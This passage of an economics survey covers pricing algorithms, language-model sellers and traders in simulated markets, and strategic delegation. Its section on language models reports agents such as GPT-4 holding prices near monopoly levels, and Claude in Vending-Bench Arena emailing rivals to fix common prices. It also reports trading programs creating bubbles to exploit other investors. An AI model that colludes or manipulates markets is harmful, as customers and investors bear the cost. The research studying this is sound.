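| Program sets its most profitable reply | $57.39 | $51.52 | $4,735 | $5,309 |
| Program always matches the slow seller | $120.00 | $120.00 | $7,200 | $7,200 |

In the second row, both prices and both profits are higher, and the fast seller gains more. It never punishes its rival, since it only does what is best for itself at each moment. In the third row, a one-line matching rule raises prices to the monopoly level. The slow seller knows that it can't win customers by cutting its price or lose them to its rival by raising it, so it picks the price that is best for both. Unlike the booksellers' rules of 2011, these rules don't raise prices beyond what people will pay.

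Brown and MacKay also collected prices for allergy drugs at five large online retailers. As their theory predicts, retailers that updated their prices more often charged less than slower retailers for the same products. This pattern doesn't prove the theory, because fast retailers may have lower costs or more price-conscious customers. The pattern still matters for policy, because a ban on collusion would not affect a program that simply responds faster than its competitors.

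### Petrol stations in Germany and sellers on Amazon

Pricing software is common. A study that Calvano and colleagues cite found that in 2015 more than a third of the vendors of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing. Firms rarely disclose what software they use, so it is much harder to tell whether the software raised prices.

The best-known field study, by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, concerns German petrol stations, which could easily buy pricing software from about 2017. The researchers couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they looked for abrupt changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change prices much more often or respond much faster to a nearby rival. Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers also predicted each station's adoption from that of the rest of its brand,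 since headquarters' decisions are less likely to depend on conditions at a single station.

In the version of the study released in 2020, adoption raised the average profit margin by about 9 percent, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted, but didn't change if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

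The software had no effect at stations without competitors, which is good evidence that it affected competition, because software that merely forecast demand better should have helped those stations too. The result for pairs of stations is also evidence that speed alone doesn't explain the effect, since one fast seller should have been enough to produce it. The year's delay could mean that the programs were slowly learning to keep prices high, or that managers gradually adjusted the software's settings once they saw how the other station responded. As Calvano and colleagues noted in 2023, field studies like this one usually can't identify the mechanism.

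Leon Musolff's study of Amazon sellers found that most repricing rules undercut a rival, but some periodically raised the price to get rivals' programs to raise theirs. The undercutting then began again from a higher level. The "Sleep mode" that Repricer.com sells works on the same principle. People designed these strategies and the programs only carried them out, so the finding is about software that helps sellers keep prices high without learning to do so itself.

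More recent evidence covers many industries but is less informative about causes. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had risen more than tenfold since 2010. Firms that adopted AI pricing also increased their markups faster. They might have done this by matching prices more closely to what each customer would pay, without affecting rivals.

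### Language models told to seek profit

Q-learning programs need a long and costly training period, so many people doubted that firms would use them. Language models can start setting prices immediately. Fish and colleagues tested them in nearly the same simulated market that the 2020 study used, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, a model received the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written earlier. It then wrote new notes and set a price. Its instructions made maximising the user's long-run profit the top priority. They didn't mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was also a program.

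Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions that differed by a sentence or two, running each 21 times. In the first, they told the model not to take actions that "undermine profitability". In the second, they invited it to try risky or aggressive options and reminded it that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and brought profits close to the monopoly level. Some of its prices were above the monopoly price, which cost both sellers and buyers money.

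Neither version would look suspicious to a shopkeeper or a regulator. The information about lower prices didn't cause the difference, because models given the first version could also state it when asked. In a third version, Fish and colleagues told the model to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make a rational seller more willing to undercut, but the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the second version. The notes even mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the new instruction drew attention to the future.

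Fish and colleagues used the model's notes to look for causes of the high prices. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the model set the price again. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The notes therefore influence prices, but these effects are much too small to explain the whole gap between competitive and actual prices.

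The evidence that the models punish each other is weaker than in the Q-learning study. When one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other's next price was lower by an average of about 1 cent under the first version of the instructions and about a fifth of a cent under the second. With retaliation this mild, a seller could probably have gained by undercutting, unless larger cuts provoked a much stronger response than these averages suggest. When Fish and colleagues matched the two versions against each other, the model with the second version charged less and earned more than its rival. This looks more like two cautious sellers avoiding a price war that neither would have started than like a well-enforced cartel. If so, a competitor more willing to cut prices could end the high prices.

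Newer models still charge high prices, though perhaps not quite as high as GPT-4's. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Average profit was 27.19, 43 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. GPT-4 had earned more even with the second version of the instructions. In a follow-up paper in 2025, the same researchers and two colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models also tended to charge high prices, to varying degrees.

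The models may do the same when they buy. In simulated auctions between two bidders, the models bid well below what the item was worth to them when reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, and the auctioneer earned less. They bid nearly the full value when reminded that higher bids win more often.

In all these experiments, the models could communicate only through their prices or bids. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run small businesses, built Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing vending machines and can email each other. Fish and colleagues mention the company's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 as a case in which models used such messages to collude. Claude, which had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, proposed common prices to its rivals, and they agreed. This was a simulation, and most shopkeepers would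 give less extreme instructions, but the same agreement between people would have been ordinary price-fixing.

Some firms already use generative AI to help set prices. Fish and colleagues name the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, which uses a language model. This doesn't show that their prices are above competitive levels. Real markets have more sellers than simulated ones, costs change, and customers can look elsewhere.

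### Why equilibrium doesn't guarantee low prices

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that language-model agents will eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game if they learn from past moves how their opponents behave and come to respond nearly as well as possible to what they have learned. The proof also assumes that the agents' initial expectations give some weight to how their opponents really play, and it excludes certain kinds of games. Kang tested this in five repeated games with Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, and the results agreed with the prediction.

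But an equilibrium is only a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a game played once, the sellers in the first example have one equilibrium price, $1.47. In a repeated game they have many. Suppose each seller charges $1.92 until someone undercuts, and $1.47 forever after. A seller that cuts its price gains $7.45 once and then loses $11.45 in every later period. Cutting therefore doesn't pay as long as

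δ / (1 − δ) × 11.45 ≥ 7.45

which holds whenever δ is at least 0.39. For any seller who values next period's dollar at more than about 40 cents today, the monopoly price is an equilibrium too. In the Q-learning study, sessions that ended in an equilibrium had an average profit gain of 85 percent, about the same as the rest.

Kang's results suggest that better reasoning could even make high prices easier to sustain. Agents that predicted only the next move and responded to it could reach the equilibrium of the one-off game, here a price of $1.47. Only agents that planned further ahead could sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. Kang calls it a "game-theoretic failure" if agents don't approach an equilibrium. By that standard, two sellers who hold prices at the monopoly level have succeeded, even though their customers pay more.

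### What competition law covers

The Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, requires some form of agreement. Sellers who watch each other's prices and independently decide not to undercut are generally acting legally, even if prices stay high. Calvano and colleagues suggest that this is tolerated partly because people find it very hard to keep prices high without talking to each other. Learning programs may make it easier, and they leave no emails or meeting minutes.

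A seller may not even know that its pricing program is keeping prices high. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, and it answered that it wouldn't. Several merchants could each ask the same question in good faith, get the same assurance and still end up charging prices above the competitive level. In a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department told companies that they need to understand how their pricing technology works, and that "'The model did it' is not compliance". His warning is about how firms should supervise their software and doesn't remove the need to prove an agreement.

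The authorities have had more success against shared software, because an agreement or an exchange of information is easier to find there. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that it reduced competition on rents by basing its recommendations on competing landlords' confidential data. In November 2025, the department and RealPage announced a proposed settlement. Under its terms, RealPage would stop using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents, train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old, and accept a monitor. The company didn't admit wrongdoing or agree to pay a fine.

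The case was about data that landlords couldn't have seen for themselves. The programs in the simulations above needed only their rivals' public prices, so similar terms wouldn't have stopped them from keeping prices high.

States have gone further. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents among them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers any "common pricing algorithm" in any industry, meaning one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans using such a program as part of a conspiracy, or pressuring someone to adopt its recommended prices. It also makes it easier to sue, since a plaintiff no longer has to rule out at the start that the sellers acted independently. But the ban probably would not cover two shops that each give a chatbot their rivals' public prices without any understanding between them.

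Authorities can demand a copy of a pricing program and test it in a simulation of the market, as Calvano and colleagues suggest. They could force a price cut and watch how the program responds, an experiment they cannot run on a sales manager. The test would work best on a program that has stopped learning. With a language model, they would also need its exact instructions and notes, since changing one sentence can alter its prices considerably.

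## Learning and language-model traders in simulated financial markets

Programs that learn to keep shop prices high could similarly learn to compete less fiercely for trading profits in financial markets. They could also all sell at once, as portfolio insurers did in 1987. So far, nearly all the evidence on both risks comes from simulations. Few firms let learning programs or language models trade on their own, and trading firms keep their methods secret, so outsiders have little data. These markets are also hard to analyze with mathematics alone, because each program keeps adjusting to others that are also adjusting. In a simulation, researchers can run the same market many times and change one feature at a time, but the results may depend on the details of an invented market.

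### Speculators that learn to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) builds on a 1985 model by Albert Kyle. In each period, a few speculators learn what an asset is worth. They trade alongside "noise traders", whose orders have nothing to do with the asset's value, and investors who buy more when the price is lower. A market maker sets the price, trying to keep it close to the asset's value without holding too much of the asset.

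Every order from a speculator moves the price towards the true value, which reduces the profit on all the speculators' trades. Suppose a share costs $50 but two speculators know it is worth $60, and every 1,000 shares they buy between them adds $1 to the price they both pay.

| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | 3,333 | $56.67 | $11,111 | $11,111 |
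| Both hold back | 2,500 | 2,500 | $55.00 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| A buys more | 3,750 | 2,500 | $56.25 | $14,063 | $9,375 |

This is the pricing problem from the previous section in another form. If both speculators hold back, the people who sell to them get $55 instead of $56.67, and the price stays further from the share's true value. The price also becomes less informative, because random orders account for more of its movement.

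Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs that could see only the asset's value and the previous period's value and price. The programs couldn't communicate, but in a wide range of conditions they learned to trade cautiously and earned more than competing speculators would have. Liquidity fell, prices became less informative, and mispricing increased.

### Retaliation in quiet markets, mistakes in noisy ones

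How the programs reached this result depended on how noisy the market was. A speculator can't see its rivals' orders, but if there is little random trading, it can infer from a surprising price that somebody has traded too much. In these markets, the programs learned to respond by trading aggressively, much as the pricing programs punished price cuts. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. It works only if prices reveal enough about rivals' trades and the speculators' own orders don't move prices too much. Dou and colleagues prove that these conditions can't both hold if there is a lot of random trading, or if other investors already keep prices close to the true value.

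The programs also made high profits in those markets, but by mistake. Suppose a small order always earns 10, while a large one earns either 30 or −6 with equal probability, for an average of 12. A program that gives its latest result half the weight starts with the correct estimate of 12 for large orders. One bad result lowers the estimate to 3, so the program switches to small orders and gets no more results that could correct the error. If the first result is good, the estimate rises to 21 and the program keeps placing large orders, but a bad result next time lowers the estimate to 7.5 and it switches anyway. Programs that learn this way abandon large orders because the results of those orders vary more, and when all the speculators do so, they all earn more.

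Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". A drop in random trading has opposite effects on them. In quiet markets it makes retaliation more effective and raises profits, but in noisy markets it reduces the mistake and lowers profits. Both routes are cases of outsiders' loss, because in quiet markets most of the extra profit comes from the investors who respond only to price, and in noisy markets it comes from the noise traders.

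All the speculators in the simulation used the same algorithm with the same settings, which made these results easier to reach. A firm with a better program could presumably exploit rivals that were too cautious. Dou and colleagues think firms wouldn't try this, because their rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. That seems doubtful, since the first firm to upgrade would earn more until the others caught up, and high-frequency traders already compete to trade milliseconds faster.

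Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which he takes to mean a secret agreement, because the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is fair for noisy markets, where the programs merely underrate large orders. It is weaker for quiet markets, where each program's caution depends on the threat of retaliation.

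### Planning traders and investors who buy after rises

The Q-learning speculators made money by trading less. Dou, Goldstein and their co-authors have since studied programs that take into account how their trades today will change the market they face later. These planning programs can make money by trading more. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026) describes a market with two further groups: positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing, but only up to a limit.

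Suppose the loop gain is 0.8, meaning that each price rise leads feedback investors to buy enough to cause another rise 0.8 times as large. If the speculators push the price up by $2, it eventually rises by $10 in total, according to the formula used for 1987. The speculators can then sell to the feedback investors near the highest price, and their sales start the same loop in reverse. They can also push the price below the asset's value first and buy cheaply. These speculators cause the price movement that others follow, whereas the traders who sold ahead of portfolio insurers in 1987 only had to predict other people's sales.

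This is hard to do as a group because, once the price is far too high, each speculator would do best to sell before the others. Anyone who spoils the plan early is also difficult to punish, because no large bubble forms. In the simulations, programs with a planning component overcame both problems without communicating. When feedback trading was strong, they settled on creating bubbles and selling out together, which made the market much more fragile.

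The result depends on many investors continuing to follow prices, and on arbitrageurs having too little money to stop them. Real investors might give up on a strategy that kept losing money, but a fund with a strict insurance rule or an investor with a stop-loss order has to sell after a fall, whatever caused it. These investors are at risk because a planning program can learn to trigger their sales deliberately.

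### Thirty investors and one fund

The speculators made money by holding back even when it was a mistake, but in other markets the same kind of mistake costs the programs' principals money. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a game, similar to a bank run, about withdrawing money from an investment fund.

Fifty investors own one share each. Thirty of them must choose whether to redeem their shares now, for a payment of 1, or stay. The other 20 always stay. The fund's assets are hard to sell quickly, so it has to sell 1.25 worth of assets to pay out 1. If *W* investors redeem, each of those who stay later receives

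(50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*) × 2θ

where θ, which ranged from 0.4 to 1 in the experiment, measures how well the fund's investments do. When θ is 0.6, the payment for staying depends on the other 29 active investors as follows.

| Others who redeem | 0 | 10 | 20 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for staying | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Staying is better if fewer than 20 of the others redeem, and redeeming is better if more than 20 do. "Everyone stays" and "everyone redeems" are therefore both equilibria, although everyone would be better off if all stayed. If θ is below 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do, and if θ is above about 0.76, staying is always better.

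Anand and colleagues first gave the decisions to 30 Q-learning programs, which they trained over 500,000 periods. Each program made about 100,000 random choices during training. The trained programs coordinated almost perfectly, redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and staying when it was higher. A level-1 player, who expects the others to choose at random, would do the same. This is a fairly good outcome, because harmful runs happened only when θ was between 0.5 and 0.56.

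### A small chance of losing everything

The programs redeemed far more often when the fund could fail. In this version, θ is the probability that the fund succeeds, and investors who stay get nothing if it fails. The average payment is the same as before, so investors who care only about averages should make the same choices. But the programs stopped redeeming only when θ reached about 0.85, well into the range where staying is better whatever the others do.

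Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so staying pays 1.60 on average. At the experiment's learning rate of 0.1, every failure lowers a program's entry for staying by 10 percent. Five failures in a row lower it from 1.60 to 0.94, below the certain payment of 1 for redeeming. Any given five attempts have a 1 in 3,125 chance of all failing, but a program faces the same situation thousands of times in training. Once it has switched to redeeming, it tries staying again only when it explores at random, which it does less and less. Its withdrawals also reduce the payment to investors who stay, which pushes other programs toward redeeming too.

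Psychologists and management researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. The same bias made the speculators avoid large orders. In the training records for θ = 0.8, the programs first learned to stay and later drifted back to redeeming. Slower learning only delayed this. Reducing the loss from failure helped more. When investors got back 0.75 after a failure instead of nothing, with the average payment unchanged, the value of θ at which the programs began to stay fell by about 0.2.

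In a full run at θ = 0.8, all 30 active investors withdraw and receive 1 each instead of an average of 1.60. The average payment to the 20 passive investors also falls from 1.60 to 1, though they make no decision.

However, the run happened mainly because each of the 30 programs separately learned to redeem too often, rather than because they reacted to each other. An earlier draft of *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) tested a single program with no others to react to, and that program also redeemed much too often when the fund could fail. A firm could detect this problem by testing its own program alone, but that test wouldn't reveal a loop between several firms' programs.

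### Thirty copies of one language model

Anand and colleagues then replaced the programs with DeepSeek's R1, an open language model that writes out its reasoning. They sent it a separate request for each of the 30 investors, with identical instructions and the lowest randomness setting. This time the possibility of failure made almost no difference, because the model compared average payments, as the theory assumes.

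But in the middle range of θ, where the best choice depends on what the others do, some copies redeemed and others stayed. The copies had done the arithmetic correctly. At θ = 0.6, for example, they put the break-even point at 20 withdrawals. But they made different predictions about the other investors. Some expected everyone to pick the outcome that was best for the group, some expected everyone to play safe, and some treated both choices as equally likely. Tiny numerical differences between runs of the model apparently led to these different predictions.

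This failure is milder than a full run. If 10 of the 30 redeem at θ = 0.6, they get 1 each and the rest get about 1.13 each, compared with 1.20 each if all had stayed. But it makes total selling harder to predict.

The copies agreed better in another version, even though each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ instead of the true figure. Each copy reasoned that the others would redeem if their estimates were below some cut-off, and worked out a similar cut-off for itself. Their choices were close to the theoretical cut-off of about 0.57, probably because this kind of game has a standard solution, which gave every copy the same way to predict the others.

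The disagreement varies between language models. In the 2025 draft, copies of OpenAI's o3-mini switched almost in unison from redeeming to staying when the fund could sell its assets at little cost. Wording also affects the copies' choices. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and investors from R1's instructions and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B", fewer copies chose the equivalent of redeeming. They suspect that talk of money makes the model more cautious.

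### Language models that herd less than professionals

Several supervisors worry that AI traders will herd, ignoring their own information to follow the crowd. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) tested this by repeating an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. The experiment uses a model by Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky, in which a single asset starts at a price of 50. There is a 15 percent chance that news has changed the asset's value to either 0 or 100. If it has, 95 percent of traders receive a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Traders act one at a time, and a market maker adjusts the price after each trade without knowing whether there was any news.

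Before each trade, participants said what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. Someone who would follow the crowd in both cases was herding. Hansen and Lee put the same questions to four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

| | Finance professionals | Language models | Language models with guidance on maximising profit |
|---|---|---|---|
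| Followed their own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |

The first two columns suggest that AI traders would make markets calmer, although the professionals didn't herd much either. In a simpler version, where everyone knew there had been news, the figures for herding were 4.9 percent and zero. Hansen and Lee also cite other researchers' experiments in which language models priced assets close to their true value, though in one the result depended on the model's settings and instructions.

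The models ignored the other traders, so they didn't herd, but ignoring them was often a mistake. In one case the previous trades were four buys, one sell and one decision not to trade, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that after a bad signal the asset had a 30 percent chance of being worth 100, so it was worth 30 and Claude should sell. But the earlier trades came mostly from people with signals of their own. To a trader who knows there has been news, each buy multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26, and each sell divides them by the same amount. Four buys and one sell make the odds about 11.5 to 1. The bad signal reduces them to about 4.9 to 1, or 83 percent, so the asset was worth about 83 and Claude should have bought it. The price was only 62 because the market maker didn't know about the news and gave each trade much less weight.

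The models behaved calmly because they did not model their opponents, and their principals missed profits as a result. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on making the most profitable decision (last column of the table), the models began to herd nearly half the time, and their average expected profit rose from 3.80 to 14.95 per decision. Part of the increase probably reflects different price histories, since herding was profitable more often in those sessions. But a trading firm would surely want its agents to work out the most profitable decision, so the last column is probably a better guide to real use than the middle one. All four models are also old, and newer ones may make this calculation without guidance.

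The models' sensible decisions also depended partly on the colours used for the signals. When green marked a good signal and red a bad one, the models followed their own signal 98.5 percent of the time. Reversing the colours cut the figure to 50.8 percent, and in a quarter of cases the models did the opposite of what both signals indicated.

### When many traders use the same model

Even if language models never copied each other, they could still trade in the same direction, because many traders may use the same model to interpret the same news. Suppose 100 traders each buy or sell 1,000 shares, and either choice is equally likely. If ρ is the correlation between any two traders' decisions, the typical size of their combined net order is

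1,000 × √(100 + 9,900ρ)

If traders decide independently, this comes to about 10,000 shares, because most purchases and sales cancel out. A correlation of 0.1 between their decisions raises it to about 33,000, and if everyone follows the same advice, it is 100,000.

A herding experiment can't detect errors that traders make because they share a model, since it gives each trader a separate signal with its own independent errors. In a real market, the signal may be a model's reading of a central bank statement that everyone has seen. If the model misreads the statement, every trader who relies on that model makes the same error at the same time. Hansen and Lee recognise shared models as a separate risk and leave it for others to study.

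Sharing a model doesn't guarantee identical trades, as the copies of R1 showed, but those copies disagreed only where the right choice depended on what others would do. When θ was very low or very high, all 30 made the same choice. Using different companies' models may not add much variety. In the version of the herding experiment with uncertain news, three of the four models followed their own signal every time, though in the simpler version the rates varied much more, from 37 to 98 percent.

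Selling together can do harm when the traders' shared reading of the news is wrong, or when the sales exceed the available liquidity and the falling price triggers more of them. If the news really is bad, the price should fall, and it may as well fall quickly. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a mathematical model to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe, because it relies on common data, it acts quickly, and each investor has more reason to sell when others are selling. The fund game contains this last feature, and Q-learning programs produced full runs there much more often than language models did. Nobody yet knows which kind of behaviour would dominate a market that mixed both kinds of program with human traders, and Anand and colleagues list such mixtures as future work.

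### The Bank of England's assessment

Supervisors treat correlated trading by AI agents as a serious possibility. A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), an April letter to the committee from Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejects the charge. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the Bank's tests will focus on herding that could make a sell-off worse.

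In a speech that June, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond similarly to the same triggers, they could increase volatility when markets are already under stress, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. The Bank is working on simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The results above suggest that this is the right question, since changing the algorithm or a few lines of instructions was enough to create or remove the problem.

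Breeden also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does, and said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw this as a possible change of policy after the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were sufficient. The speech describes a market meltdown set off by faulty AI models as a possibility to prepare for, and gives no example of one that has happened.

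## Giving an agent aims that differ from one's own

In the cases so far, principals gave their agents aims close to their own, such as selling a book at a profit or limiting a fund's losses. A principal can sometimes do better by choosing an agent with different aims, because rivals respond to what the agent will do. Economists call this strategic delegation. They developed the theory for negotiators and company managers, but it applies at least as well to software, whose aims are easier to choose.

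### A buyer who can't pay more

The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a seller would accept anything above $15,000 for a house and knows that it is worth $20,000 to the buyer. Any price in between is better for both than no sale, so each can hope the other will give way. The buyer can claim that $16,000 is the limit, but the seller has no reason to believe it.

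Now suppose the buyer is acting for a company whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months. If the seller knows this, they must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling wrote that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength", and here the company gets a better price because its agent has less freedom.

A delegate can also help by having incentives of its own. Schelling's example is a motor insurer settling a claim out of court. The insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver can, because it will face more claims later and needs a reputation for carrying out such threats.

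Schelling saw two weaknesses in this tactic. The other side may be able to bypass the agent and bargain with whoever has the power to release it. Both sides can also use the tactic at once. If the seller's agent can't accept less than $19,000, there is no sale, even though one would have made the two sides $5,000 better off in total. Schelling imagined people bargaining by letter, with each offer binding once signed, so that both may sign before either has read the other's letter.

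### Managers who earn more by selling more

In 1985 the economist John Vickers applied the idea to competing firms whose managers care about output as well as profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who reward managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. The owners choose the pay schemes first. The managers then learn each other's schemes and decide how much to produce. A manager's pay rises with

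*w* × profit + (1 − *w*) × revenue

where *w* is the weight on profit. Since profit is revenue minus cost, this is the same as revenue minus *w* times cost. A manager with a weight of 0.625 therefore treats a dollar of cost as 62.5 cents, and produces more than a manager who maximises profit.

Suppose two firms make the same product, the price is $100 minus their total output, and each unit costs $40. A manager's best output is then

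(100 − 40*w* − rival's output) / 2

so every extra unit that a manager expects from the rival reduces its own output by half a unit.

| Weight on profit | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 20 | 20 | $60 | $400 | $400 |
| A 0.625, B 1 | 30 | 15 | $55 | $450 | $225 |
| Both 0.7 | 24 | 24 | $52 | $288 | $288 |
| A 1, B 0.7 | 16 | 28 | $56 | $256 | $448 |

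In the second row, A's owner has chosen the best scheme against a rival that maximises profit. A's manager acts as if a unit cost $25 and makes 30 units. B's manager knows this and cuts back to 15. A's owner gains only because B cuts back. If B had kept making 20 units, A's manager would have made 27.5 and A's owner would have earned only about $344.

But B's owner can do the same thing. When each owner chooses the best scheme given the other's, both use a weight of 0.7 and earn $288. An owner who goes back to rewarding profit while the other does not earns only $256. Buyers gain about $352 from the lower price and higher output, more than the $224 the two owners lose together.

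Owners reward managers for something besides profit only when a few firms compete. A monopolist has no rival to influence, and Fershtman and Judd prove that the weight on profit in managers' pay approaches one as the number of firms grows. Uncertainty about costs also brings owners closer to rewarding profit alone, unless the firms' costs rise and fall together.

An owner could avoid all this by ordering its manager to make 20 units whatever happens. A rival can't manipulate a manager who doesn't react, so in a market without uncertainty, two such orders would preserve the $400 profits. Fershtman and Judd reply that owners want managers to adjust to conditions the owners can't foresee. Firms likewise use most software agents because the agents can respond to the market, which gives rivals a reason to influence those responses.

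### Why price competition reverses the result

A firm's best reply is to make less when a rival makes more, but usually to charge more when a rival charges more. An owner whose firm competes on price therefore wants the rival to expect high prices from its manager. Fershtman and Judd find that both owners choose a weight on profit above one, which in effect penalizes the manager for revenue.

Suppose two sellers each sell 86 units, minus 2 for every dollar of their own price and plus 1 for every dollar of their rival's price, and each unit costs $20 to supply. If both managers maximise profit, they charge $42 and each firm earns $968. Under Fershtman and Judd's formula, both owners choose a weight of 1.15, so the managers act as if a unit cost $23 and charge $44. Each firm then earns $1,008, and this time the loss falls on outsiders, the buyers who pay $2 more per unit.

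An owner who makes the change alone earns about $972, while the rival earns about $1,003. Each owner would prefer the other to change first, but both gain from making the change. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also concluded that delegation makes firms that compete on quantity more competitive and firms that compete on price more collusive. The fast reaction rules described earlier raise prices for a similar reason, since they change what a rival can expect from a price cut.

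### Whether rivals can see the aims and rely on them

These results require that the rival knows the agent's aims and that the principal can't secretly change them. In the quantity example, A's owner earns less by adopting the new scheme if B's manager doesn't know about it and keeps making 20 units. If B's manager believes an announcement of the scheme and cuts back to 15, A's owner would gain by secretly telling its own manager to maximise profit after all. A's manager would then make 22.5 units, and the owner would earn about $506 instead of $450. A sensible rival would foresee this and ignore the announcement, so both firms would make 20 units and earn $400 each.

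Two owners who compete on quantity are therefore jointly better off when neither can make a binding commitment, while two who compete on price are jointly better off when both can make one.

Fershtman and Judd thought the conditions were reasonable for managers. Firms seldom change managers' contracts, and managers who compete repeatedly would presumably work out each other's incentives. Each owner also wants its manager's incentive scheme to become known.

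Software can make an agent's aims easier to show. A firm can publish its agent's code, and *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) gives the example of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain such as Ethereum and can inspect each other. But ordinary programs are easy to change: a firm can edit a language model's instructions in seconds, and a rival that has read the published version can't tell whether the model still uses it. Software therefore makes secret changes harder only if something outside the firm's control prevents it from changing the code.

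Rivals often know much less about an agent than its code would tell them. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that rivals may be able to question a model without seeing how it works inside, or may know only which company's model it is. Even a language model's exact instructions may be a poor guide to its behaviour. Hadfield and Koh cite work that questions whether these models have stable preferences that people can steer. In Project Deal, which the next section covers, instructions about how to bargain had little effect.

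### Programs that read each other's code

If programs can read each other's code, principals can also commit themselves that way. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004. Each principal submits a program, each program receives the other's code as input, and the programs choose their actions. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither principal could do better by submitting a different program.

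In the quantity example, both owners could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, make 15 units. Otherwise make 20." Both then make 15, the price is $70 and each owner earns $450. If one owner submits anything else, the rival makes 20 units and that owner can earn at most $400. Without access to the code, the arrangement would fail, because an owner could make 22.5 units against the rival's 15 and earn about $506.

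Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can reach any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee for itself. This includes poor outcomes, such as the equilibrium between two programs that always make 20 units. Letting programs read each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it.

Programs that cooperate only with identical copies of themselves are also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two such programs won't cooperate if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, even if they do the same thing. Researchers have found two ways around this.

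- A program can search for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperate only if it finds one. Two such programs seem to be stuck, since each one's cooperation depends on the other's. But a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that refer to their own provability, shows that both find the proof if the maximum length is large enough.
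- A program can run a simulation of the other and copy what it does. Since the simulated program may start a simulation too, this could go on forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe programs that avoid this by cooperating without looking in a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is one in ten, the chain of simulations ends after about ten steps on average.

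The simulation method only requires running the other program, so it could work with programs nobody can interpret, such as language models. It becomes harder with three or more players because each simulation can start several others.

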